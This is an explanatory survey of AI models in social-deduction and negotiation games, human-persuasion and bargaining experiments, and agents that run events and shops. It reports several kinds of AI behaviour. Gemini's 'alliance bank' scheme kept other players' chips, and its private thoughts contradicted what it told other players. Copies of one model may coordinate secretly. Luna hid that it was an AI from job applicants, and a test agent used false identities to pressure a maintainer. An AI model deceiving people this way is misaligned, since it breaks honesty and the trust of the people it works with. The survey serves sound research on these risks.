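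The other two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B, won none of the seven-chip games.

Gemini's best-known tactic was to propose an "alliance bank" that would hold the other players' chips for safekeeping. Once it had the chips, it declared the bank closed and kept them. The models could also write private thoughts, which revealed some of their planning. In 107 logged cases, Gemini's thoughts contradicted what it told the other players. GPT-OSS never used the private channel, so comparing thoughts with statements could not have revealed any lies it planned.

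The post interprets the reversal to mean that simple tests underestimate how well models can deceive. The bank fits this, since a scheme that starts with building trust needs time to work. But a longer game also gives a weak model more chances to misread the position or forget an agreement. A reader of the post objected that Gemini's opponents were three small open models and that a 90% win rate against them "isn't much of a contest". The reversal is good evidence that a short game can give the wrong ranking, but weaker evidence that deception was the reason.

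When four copies of Gemini played one another, the banks disappeared. The copies took turns under what they called a "rotation protocol" and won about equally often. That result means little, since identical players should come out roughly even whatever they do. The banks may have disappeared because Gemini exploits opponents it considers weak and deals fairly with those it considers its equals. Or copies of a model may have the same expectations and easily settle on the same arrangement, as they do in self-play.

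### Whether a model's rank is stable

The strongest models tend to do well in all these games, but below the very top, a model's rank can change a lot between games. Kimi-K2 scored about as well as o3 in full-press Diplomacy. In Agent Island, o3 won 12 of its 46 games, almost twice an equal share, while Kimi-K2 won none of its 16. Sixteen games is a small sample, and the opponents were much stronger than the small model both had faced in Diplomacy. Still, the results fit the earlier evidence that Kimi-K2 did well on the board but was on poor terms with the other players, which would be a serious handicap in a game decided by votes.

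GPT-5.4 ranks below Claude Opus 4.6 in Clocktower but above it in Agent Island. Blanco reports that Astra is 580 points above GPT-5.4 in Patel's Clocktower rankings, which puts GPT-5.4 about 150 points below Opus 4.6. By the Elo formula, Opus should win 70% of games between them. In Agent Island, their skill values give GPT-5.4 a 57% chance of finishing ahead of Opus. The reversal isn't certain, because the Agent Island intervals overlap and OpenAI models' preference for one another may have helped GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4's standing relative to Opus clearly differs between the two games.

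GPT-OSS won most of the short So Long Sucker games but came last in a Werewolf tournament run by the company Foaster. Each game had two secret werewolves among six players, and The Decoder reports that every pair of models met ten times in each role. GPT-5 was clearly first. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* says the company picked models that already played reasonably well, so the last-placed model isn't necessarily a bad player.

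The models' behavior varies less than their skill. In Diplomacy, elimination games and So Long Sucker, some models reassured a partner while planning to betray it, and wrote the plan down in private. The wording of one prompt or the quirks of one harness is unlikely to explain this, but all these games reward a well-timed betrayal.

The Claude models were peaceful in Every's Diplomacy games, but this did not carry over to the other games. In the elimination game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped its closest ally, and in Clocktower, Opus 5.5 led the Saint into a trap. These are different versions of Claude, so training may explain the change. A simpler explanation is that an evil player in Clocktower is told that its role is to deceive, whereas a Diplomacy player can choose to be loyal.

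### Copies as partners

Patel's design, in which a model's teammates are all copies of it, probably makes secret coordination look easier than it would be in a mixed group. *AI #194* raises the possibility that a model may find it easier to coordinate with itself than with others, and that it may be able to detect its copies. When Alex offered to be sacrificed, Harper ran on the same model, so it was likely to see the plan's merits immediately. A human accomplice or another company's model might have needed persuading or panicked under questioning.

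Murphy found that models seem to favour others from the same company, even behind anonymous names. That makes this worry more plausible, as does the peaceful behaviour of the four Geminis. For some safety questions, though, a team of copies is the right thing to test. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model needs to know whether they could conspire, and Patel's results suggest that the newest models could be good at it. Those results are less informative about whether a model could lead a group of people.

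Changing one seat at a time is a cleaner way to measure one model's contribution. The LessWrong post *Hidden role games as a trusted model eval* does this with a one-night version of Werewolf. The players use pseudonyms, and other models replace the baseline, GPT-5 mini, one at a time. If a team does better after a swap, the new model is probably the reason.

### When the rules call for lying

An evil player in Clocktower who tells the truth loses, so the game can show how well a model lies but not whether it would choose to. In So Long Sucker, a player has to betray someone to win but doesn't necessarily have to deceive anyone, as a commenter on the post about the game pointed out. The player could offer a deal with a stated chance of betrayal and win by making better trades than the others. Gemini therefore chose to use its bank, although the game required some kind of betrayal.

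Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues designed the game LieCraft to deal with this problem. Players choose for themselves whether to cooperate with the group or work against it, then pursue that strategy over a series of missions. A model that chooses the hostile side and lies well has shown both willingness to deceive and skill at it, which the other games can't separate.

LieCraft appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, as did the Diplomacy harness. Patel, Clocktower Radio, Foaster and the people who ran the elimination and So Long Sucker experiments published their results themselves. Several have released code or game records, so others can check the work, but most of the striking episodes still depend on one person's reading of the transcripts.

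All of these rankings also come from games without human players. People can play against the models on the website for Patel's benchmark, but those games don't count toward his ratings. A human group might have been just as impressed when the Undertaker confirmed Harper's accusation, or an experienced player might have asked whether Harper had given up a teammate on purpose.

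## Experiments in which AI persuades or bargains with people

Outside board games, researchers have tested how well AI systems persuade and bargain with ordinary people over politics, charity and small sums of money. Persuasion can mean several things. In Diplomacy, an AI playing France might convince Italy's player that Germany is a threat, get him to write one support order, or keep him supporting France year after year even though each order weakens his own border. Researchers have measured changes of opinion and single small acts in thousands of people. They have much less evidence on cooperation that is both repeated and risky, which a lasting alliance needs.

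### Changing opinions

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

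The researchers tried to make the human side strong. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to take part. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

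| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Conversations with the AI models raised agreement by about 13 or 14 points more than a neutral chat did, while conversations with debaters raised it by about 8 points more. Forty-three of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

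The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People therefore seem to respond to facts, or at least to a large number of claims, while the small model that Duffy and colleagues tested in Diplomacy hardly responded to reasons. The AI's claims were not always true, and some models were far less accurate than the human persuaders.

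The chat software also slowed the humans down. They couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, so a canvasser with a prepared script might have done better. Still, a coalition organiser who works by text can use an AI's speed, and the experiment measures that advantage fairly. Nobody can deliver 300 words in a second in a meeting or phone call, so the experiment is weaker evidence about those.

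The participants were paid to pay attention. Outside an experiment, most people would ignore a stranger who wanted to spend a quarter of an hour on the state pension age. This weakens the estimate of how much an AI could shift opinion in everyday life more than it weakens the comparison with experts, because the debaters and canvassers also had paid participants to persuade.

The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They also didn't ask them to guess, because most people took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. Yet people in Wongkamjan and colleagues' Diplomacy games, who knew that some players were bots, were much less willing to adopt suggestions from CICERO than from other people.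 The two findings are compatible, because a Diplomacy player who is misled by an AI may lose territory, while a participant who is misled into changing his mind about the pension age loses nothing.

### Getting people to act

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had already raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves.

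In the results published in June 2026, compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised an extra 17.2 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.4 pence. The claim that AI was nearly three times as effective comes from these figures, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence. The AI's 10.8 pence lead over the canvassers is more certain, with a confidence interval of 6.4 to 15.1 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, so it did not raise the extra money by wearing them down.

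A donation is better evidence than a change on a rating scale because it costs the donor money. But participants could give at most £1, from a bonus they had just received.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to take a wider range of actions, in a study of 14,779 British adults. AI models spent about seven minutes urging each participant to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

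Participants in the first experiment could also raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. The result was much weaker than the one for signatures. Clicking is a poor imitation of real effort, but this is the closest either study came to asking a recruit to carry out a dull task.

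How well an AI changes people's opinions may not predict how well it gets them to act. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was only 0.05, though with so few data points a moderate correlation, up to about 0.5, is still possible. In the second experiment, an approach based on information about the issue changed opinions the most but raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 percentage points. An approach that let the model combine several techniques, such as helping people plan the act or asking for a small commitment first, raised it by 23.7 points.

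The two effects also appeared in different people. Conversations changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but produced signatures mainly among those who already did. As with CICERO's requests, this limits the evidence, because people have little reluctance to overcome when they sign a petition they agree with. An AI building a group would be less limited by this, because it could look for sympathisers and leave everyone else alone.

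### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants in their four experiments to a follow-up survey. Participants in the first two opinion experiments typically answered ten months after their conversation, and those in the third after five months. The effects on their opinions had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader had been an AI or a human. Participants in the donation experiment, typically four and a half months after their conversation, received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. This time the researchers detected no effect of the earlier conversation.

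The fading hardly matters when someone only has to act once, as with a donation or a petition signature. But an ally has to act repeatedly, and one conversation evidently doesn't create a lasting habit of giving. An AI could talk to the same person every week, but the researchers haven't tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, strengthen it, or start to annoy people.

### Bargaining for money

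In persuasion experiments, one side asks and the other decides. Bargaining is closer to the position of France and Italy before the attack on Munich, because both sides want something and either can refuse.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people in a laboratory bargain over 100 points with another person or with an AI agent based on one of OpenAI's GPT models. Player 1 makes the first offer. If player 2 refuses it, player 2 makes a counter-offer, and if player 1 refuses that, player 1 makes a final offer. If player 2 refuses the final offer, both get nothing. Each new stage reduces the value of player 1's points to 60% of their value in the previous stage and player 2's to 40%, so a 60–40 split is worth 36 and 16 points in the second stage and 21.6 and 6.4 in the third. Participants played ten rounds with changing partners. The researchers paid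 them for one round chosen at random, at 40 yen a point, so the most anyone could earn from the bargaining was 4,000 yen.

The rules make generous offers easy to identify. If both players cared only about money, player 1 could demand almost everything in the final stage, which would be worth about 36 points after two delays. To match that, player 2 would have to offer 60 points in the second stage (60 × 0.6 = 36) and would keep 40, worth 16 after the delay. Player 1 could therefore open by offering a little over 16 points and expect player 2 to accept. An opening offer well above 16 suggests that player 1 cares about fairness or fears that player 2 will reject an unfair offer.

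People made larger offers to other people than to the AI. But they did not reach agreement significantly sooner with other people, and they were about as willing to accept an unfair offer from either. In another version of the game, the AI's earnings could go to another participant. People then reached agreement with the AI sooner and accepted more of its unfair offers, although they did not make it significantly better offers. People may therefore agree more readily with an AI that bargains for somebody else than with one that bargains for itself.

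How much value an AI gains seems to depend on the kind of bargain. Fu and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people acting as retailers negotiated with language models acting as suppliers. The results were mostly similar to those between two people, but the models obtained higher wholesale prices when the retailer carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange structured offers. *PieArena* tested models against people and one another on cases from business-school negotiation courses, and found that several did at least as well as top students.

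An AI can score well in one negotiation and still leave its partner unwilling to deal with it again. In a study of imagined job negotiations by Sondern and colleagues (2025), also described by Fu and colleagues, people expected to trust an AI less than a human counterpart and to feel less satisfied afterwards. Giving the AI an avatar didn't help. Such expectations are weaker evidence than ratings from people who had just made a deal, but Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many people would accept a lower payment to bargain with a human instead of an AI. If potential coalition members feel the same way, better arguments may not be enough for an AI organiser to recruit them.

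### When two players can leave out a third

A two-player negotiation has no coalition to join or be left out of. Outside board games, it is hard to find experiments in which an AI system bargains with two or more people who could make a deal without it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) used a three-player chip-trading game, but people and language models played in separate groups. The people made concessions out of a sense of fairness, while the models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) used the same kind of game and gave people an AI to advise them, coach them or trade on their behalf. Neither study required the AI to persuade people to accept it as a partner in its own right.

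Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, came closer to the problem of forming a coalition. They put 2,234 people into groups of three and labelled some of them "AI" on the other players' screens. Every player was human, and nobody could see their own label, so the experiment measured only how people treat a partner they believe is an AI.

Each group had to divide 12 points, and any two players could settle the division without the third. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. If two players finalized a deal for six points each 20 seconds into the round, each would get about £1.28 and the third player would get nothing. All three could also agree to share. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, and players were paid for one round chosen at random.

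| In groups with both labels | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.88 | £0.73 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £1.00 | £0.87 |

Players with the AI label earned about 18% less. Other players left them out slightly more often, but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The terms were worse from the first offer. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Telling people that the AI was acting for a human made little difference to the gap, which fits Fu and colleagues' finding that a human beneficiary did not lead to better offers.

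A gap of 18% would make it harder for an AI to lead a group, but not prohibitively so, since the players labelled "AI" still joined more than four deals in five. Players could only propose divisions and agree to them, so those with the AI label couldn't explain, reassure or promise anything. In the persuasion experiments, the AIs could talk at length, but their identity wasn't disclosed. Letting a persuasive AI talk in a game like this one, while identified as an AI, would show whether persuasion can make up for the label.

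### Repeated and risky cooperation

The gap in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment showed little sign of changing over ten rounds, but the people behind the labels weren't trying to earn trust as an AI. Other research gives more reason to think that an AI could earn it. Godazgar and colleagues cite *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people choose partners, as evidence that the effect of disclosing an AI's identity changes as people gain experience with the AI. They also cite Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), who found that language models could overcome people's bias against machines by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically.

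The donation and petition experiments also asked participants to risk little. Someone who gives away £1 of a bonus knows the full cost in advance and never has to rely on the AI again. In Diplomacy, Italy's player has to leave his border exposed and trust that France won't use the opening. Outside a game, a recruit might have to spend savings, break a rule at work or keep a secret from friends, and then do it again after something has gone wrong. Ethics boards would be unlikely to allow experiments that asked people to take the more dangerous of these risks.

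Researchers could run a safer experiment in which an AI recruits people for a shared task lasting several weeks. They would give each participant some money, to be lost if the others failed to do their part, and let participants leave at any time. Human organisers would have to run other groups under the same rules, ideally including some groups whose members already knew the organiser. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that an AI's advantage over human persuaders who are strangers to the audience may not extend to those the audience knows and trusts, and most people who get others to take risks for them are not strangers to them.

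## AI systems organising and managing groups of people

Since 2025, a few language models have organised people outside games and laboratories. They worked as agents, which means they could use tools such as email and a web browser and keep working on a task over many steps. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, groups of agents planned two events in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI in real businesses, let other models hire workers and manage a shop. People did much of what the agents asked, in one case for months. Whether this counts as coalition management depends a lot on why they did it.

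Suppose an AI is playing France in a game of Diplomacy, and the person playing Italy supports its attack on Munich. France might be paying him £20 for every support order. The organiser of the game might have told him to take instructions from France. He might know that France is a bot and want to see what it does next. Or France might have persuaded him to do something he wouldn't otherwise have done, which is what most alliances in Diplomacy need. An AI agent can also get work done through pay, authority delegated by an employer, or curiosity about an AI project, but an agent that relies on these won't be able to get people to cooperate without a budget, without an employer behind it, or once the novelty has gone.

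### A reading in Dolores Park

In the AI Village, each agent has its own computer, and all of them share a chat that human visitors can join. The spring 2025 group began with o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 joined later. The agents ran for two hours a day. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, they set themselves the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. On 18 June, 23 people gathered in a San Francisco park to hear the story and vote on how it should continue. AI Digest calls this the first event organised by AI.

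| Task | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Proposed a story, then added an event | Staff hinted that a story alone was unambitious, and a Twitter user suggested the event |
| Finding a place | Sent eight emails to venues in 26 days, then chose Dolores Park | Staff told them to stop looking for venues and pick a park |
| Publicity | Posted on Twitter and made a sign-up form | Someone reported that the form didn't work |
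| Finding a host | Emailed two people who had signed up, and posted a public request | Both people agreed, and a third volunteered and took the job |
| The reading | Wrote the story and slides, and fixed a mistake during the event | The host read aloud and counted votes, and AI Digest found someone to stream it |
| Food | Tried to order pizza without any money | A running club nearby happened to give away three pizzas |

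The agents did real organising work here, particularly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran the publicity and found the host. But they were bad at working out what resources they had. o3 made up a budget, and Sonnet relied on it to negotiate with a venue before finding out that the venue cost $7,500. o3 then made up a mailing list of 93 people. The agents spent four days looking for the list, although several people told them it had never existed. Diplomacy doesn't test this part of organising, because the possible partners are already in the game.

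In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Larissa Schiavo describes hosting the event. She saw Sonnet's request on Twitter the day before the reading and offered to help. Fifteen minutes later, Sonnet emailed her the place, the time and a clear list of her tasks. She then wrote back three times and got no answer, because the agents had gone offline for the day. She went to the park anyway, with her own laptop and satellite internet connection. The slides reached her at 6:08 p.m., less than an hour before the start.

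A less reliable volunteer might have given up, and the agents could not have prevented it. Schiavo says she persisted because she takes her word seriously. She volunteered mainly out of curiosity, and she suspects the audience came for the same reason. She was working with Eleos AI Research, an organisation concerned with whether AI systems could be conscious, and she knew most of the people who came, including her fiancé and one of her bosses. Some of them may have come because of her and not because of anything the agents wrote, though one person said they had flown in from Texas.

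The one hint of something like persuasion is that the agents had listed Schiavo as their "PRIMARY HOPE", a phrase she admits flattered her, though she thinks this was probably unintentional. It may have made her a little more determined to turn up, but it can't explain why she volunteered, because she had already offered to host by then.

AI Digest's staff could overrule the agents at any time, and their decision to end the venue search probably saved the event. In the park, Schiavo could have changed or stopped anything, since the agents had no one else there to act for them.

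### The second event

A year later, AI Digest repeated the exercise with newer models and much more support. According to the opening message, included in AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), four agents had a budget of $1,000 and a week of help from Schiavo, an experienced event organiser. She could spend the money at their request and push back on their plans. The rest of the page is a summary by another model, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.

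Many of the earlier difficulties disappeared. Schiavo suggested two venues, the agents chose one with room for about 150 people, and she signed the rental agreement on the first day. The agents wrote the programme, built websites for the activities and rehearsed their parts. Claude Fable 5, which joined on the second day, went through the materials as a shy guest who wouldn't ask for help. It found an activity that such a guest could not have finished alone, and the agents fixed it before the event.

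More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, fewer than in 2025 despite better models, a proper venue and a professional organiser. The first event had the novelty of being a world first, and free events tend to lose many of the people who sign up, so the lower turnout doesn't show that the agents had become worse at attracting people. Sign-ups also rose to 37 after AI Digest's newsletter went out, so they don't measure how many people the agents could attract on their own. Without a similar event by a human organiser using the same newsletter, it is hard to say whether 15 is a poor result.

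The agents' main weakness was now managing people live. When Schiavo gave the cue for the welcome, Claude Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond because it was busy reorganising its memory. Kimi K2.6 missed its turn in a later demonstration, and Schiavo eventually suggested that the others improvise. The agents also had a poor view of the room. When a guest held up a coat hanger, three of them named three different objects, all wrong. By contrast, a Diplomacy player gets a complete and accurate description of the board every turn, and a person running a party can look around.

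Schiavo's reason for cooperating had also changed, because she was a curious volunteer in 2025 but AI Digest had assigned her to help in 2026. This makes the later case closer to delegated authority. She also had considerable authority over the agents, who reversed their rule against QR codes on printed material within an hour of her objecting to it. The arrangement resembled a client working with an event planner more than a leader with a follower.

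### Hiring one worker

Andon Labs asked its office agent, Bengt, to have a gym assembled. Bengt could use a computer and a phone but couldn't do physical work, so it found a worker online. As Andon Labs describes in *towards a happy future with ai employers*, Bengt called him with instructions, watched his progress through a camera, paid him and left a good review. It did not tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching.

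The worker, Vadim, had guessed the first part because Bengt "sounded like a bot" on the phone. He had no complaints. Booking was easy, payment was fast, and he was used to gig work that involved little contact with the customer. Bengt also paid ten times the minimum wage, which is enough to explain why he came.

An agent evidently doesn't need much social skill to get a stranger to do a physical job. The gig market already supplies what an organiser would otherwise have to build, including a pool of willing people and a way to pay them. An agent with enough money could probably hire ten workers for ten parts of a project without any of them knowing about the others. That would be a group effort without a coalition, because the workers wouldn't have to trust one another or agree on a plan.

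This matters for the concern that a model could cause harm by dividing up the work. But assembling a gym is legal, brief and ordinary, so Vadim's example doesn't show that workers would accept a job that looked suspicious, or that they would keep the customer's secret if they worked out what the job was for.

### Luna and the shop

Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, is a longer test with several employees. It opened on 1 April 2026 under an agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Andon Labs told Luna to open a store and make a profit.

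| Task | What Luna did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Chose the stock, prices, brand and opening hours | A three-year lease, $100,000 and a bank card |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed applicants and chose the staff | A legal employer, guaranteed pay and employment rights |
| Daily work | Sent instructions by Slack, a workplace messaging service, and approved leave | Three employees to open the shop, fill the shelves and remind Luna of things |
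| Attendance | Wrote a policy, then lost track of it | A prompt from Andon Labs to look for it |
| Dismissal | Recommended a warning, then dismissal | Further prompting, a review and the dismissal itself |

Luna recruited through the job site Indeed. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) puts the number of interviews at about 20, each lasting 5 to 15 minutes. Luna offered some applicants work after a single call. When it looked for a painter, it picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because it made a mistake in the location menu on the business directory Yelp.

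Luna also left out of the job advertisement that the manager was an AI. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna reasoned that mentioning this would "likely deter good applicants". That is plausible, since Godazgar and colleagues found that people offered worse terms to partners labelled as AI. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna did explain that it was an AI and had no face.

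Luna's choice of staff makes curiosity a less likely explanation here than in the park. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of interest in the project, because they had no retail experience. The people it hired had a normal reason to work in a shop, since they were paid.

### An employee who was late 17 times

One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but had forgotten it, and the lateness continued for months. Andon Labs finally told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting. Lab staff then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

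Andon Labs announced this as the first known case of an AI boss firing a human employee. But people seem to have made much of the decision. LobsterBlog, a commentary that draws on a report in *TIME*, claims that the human manager had made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome. If so, Luna mostly agreed to a decision that someone else had reached. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, the agent claims that it can "technically" fire people, but it had neither noticed the reason for this dismissal nor carried it out.

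The accounts differ on what Luna did before that. The Next Web reports that it gave progressive warnings and arranged more training. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays reporting by the *New York Times*, counts 27 late arrivals among all the staff and says Luna's only response was some version of "no worries". Both can be true only if Luna gave the warnings separately from those replies. The Next Web also names the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas Andon Labs' announcement, reproduced in Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* (2026), names Claude Opus 4.8.

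A newer model didn't solve the problem. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee said they would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue".

This weakness is surprising, given how readily models drop their allies in games. One explanation is that players in those games are told to win at the others' expense, whereas Luna was dealing with its own staff and was told, more generally, to make a profit. Andon Labs' earlier *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar problem, that the company's shop agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. Memory must be part of the explanation too, since an agent can't enforce the rule if it has forgotten it.

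### Who was managing whom

Andon Labs, which formally employs everyone at the shop, gave Luna its authority. The employees' wages are guaranteed, so Luna's goodwill hardly affects what they earn. They have good reason to follow Luna's instructions even if it doesn't persuade them, because their employer put it in charge.

Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* quotes an employee of a shop managed by an AI called Luna, who said it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop in the morning, said Luna was probably the most lenient boss she had ever had, but added, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the rota and had to email everyone to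 ask whether somebody could come in.

So the team worked partly because its members made up for their manager. Something similar happened at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. According to Fortune (2026), its agent, Mona, advertised for a barista, screened the applications, held phone interviews and made job offers without help. But it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the lab's account of what followed. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later set up a "Hall of Shame" for Mona's strangest orders, on a shelf that customers could see. They did their jobs but evidently didn't feel they had to take their manager very seriously.

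The team still needed Luna. In June, two visitors tried to buy something while Luna was offline, and the employee couldn't take their money because no one had authorised the staff to accept payment. The visitors received two mugs after about two weeks of emails, and both were broken. An agent can therefore be necessary to a group without leading it well, if the group needs its permission to act.

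Andon Labs could overrule Luna throughout. A monitoring system alerts the lab if Luna breaks its instructions, and staff can step in through Slack. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said that the lab would have blocked an illegal or unethical dismissal. These protections are sensible, but they make the trial less informative about an agent working on its own. The employees knew that a company run by humans was responsible for their jobs, and they might have been less patient with Luna's mistakes otherwise.

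The shop's finances are little evidence of how well Luna manages people, because a gift shop can fail over its rent or stock even if its manager gets on well with the staff. Luna hadn't made a profit by August, and Entrepreneur describes it as $62,000 down. LobsterBlog gives a balance of $61,186, which implies a loss of about $39,000, so Entrepreneur may have mistaken the money left for the money lost. The shop was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

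### Signs of persuasion

None of these trials clearly shows an agent persuading someone to make a significant sacrifice. The closest case is Sonnet's request for a host, which got a stranger, Schiavo, to give up an evening without pay. Schiavo already found the project interesting, much as the AI in the petition experiment mainly got signatures from people who supported the cause. She also risked little beyond some embarrassment in a park.

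There is better evidence of people persuading the agents. In Project Vend, an earlier trial, Andon Labs and Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, and employees there talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Visitors to the AI Village's chat got the agents to spend time on cat pictures and emails about budgies. They also sometimes helped, for example by pointing out that the agents had no budget. An agent that accepts whatever its followers tell it will struggle to hold them to a plan, especially if one of them wants the plan to fail.

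An agent that tries to influence people without their employer's backing may meet more resistance. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that a test agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. The large cooperating groups in the incidents of 2026 were made up of AI agents, so they don't show that a model can recruit a group of people either.

### A comparison with human leaders

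Petersson thinks that a human boss would probably have fired the late employee much sooner. He may well be right, but the shop had no human manager to compare with Luna. Andon Labs did replay the dismissal with seven leading models, and claims that most would have made the same decision. The replay is closer to a controlled test because every model faces the same problem, but it only tests what a model recommends once it has been given the facts. It can't test whether employees would come to work on time for that model, or whether the model would have noticed the lateness by itself.

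Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) notes that the lab's Stockholm café is also billed as a "controlled experiment". One café with one agent can show what goes wrong, but it can't separate the manager's effect from that of good baristas.

To estimate how much a human leader contributes to a team's performance, Harvard researchers randomly assigned each leader to six teams of human followers in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025). The leader collected information from the team and made the final decision. A leader whose teams kept doing better than expected was probably contributing something, since luck was unlikely to explain six strong results. People also led teams of AI agents in the experiment, but the study didn't test AI leaders. Adding them to the human-team part would allow a direct comparison with human leaders.

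A shop could run a simpler version. An agent and a human manager could take alternate months with the same staff, budget and powers, both communicating only by Slack so the human gained no advantage from being in the room. This would compare how well they used the authority their employer gave them. To measure persuasion, each manager could ask staff for a favour, such as taking an unpopular shift for no extra pay, with a guarantee that refusing would have no consequences. The number who agreed, and how many of them agreed again the following month, would come much closer to measuring what keeps an alliance together.

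## Whether skill in games carries over to human groups

A Diplomacy player can't pay its allies or give them orders, so its success is stronger evidence of skill than that of an agent like Luna, whose staff followed instructions because their employer had put it in charge. But real groups differ from seven players at a board in many ways that would either help or hinder an AI. A few studies have tested whether skill carries over, mostly with human leaders or with no people at all.

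### The case for transfer

Someone who organises a strike has to find colleagues who would gain from it, persuade them, agree on a date, keep them from giving up after a week, and notice when some would rather settle. A Diplomacy player who controls France does much the same to take Munich with Italy's help. Both have to work out what other people want and what they will do if they don't get it, and that skill doesn't depend on armies or provinces.

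CICERO also showed that people will coordinate with a machine. Its league partners were human, and in later games its messages changed some people's orders. DORA's poor results had suggested that an AI might cooperate well only with copies of itself, and CICERO's results reduce that concern.

General-purpose models strengthen the case that skill in games carries over to other settings. CICERO's language model had learned from human games of Diplomacy, so its skill might have been useless elsewhere. The models that Duffy and colleagues tested had no special training for the game, so whatever they do well in it comes from abilities they also bring to other tasks. It is less clear which abilities those are. If a model wins mainly by reading the board well, as o3 partly did, that ability may carry over without helping it to persuade anyone.

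### What a game settles in advance

The main argument against skill in games carrying over to human groups is that a game fixes the goal, the members, the timetable and the measure of success, which a leader normally has to work out. The company Every recommends games for studying models partly because they have "rules, clocks, standings". These features make a game easy to score, but they also spare players much of the work of organising.

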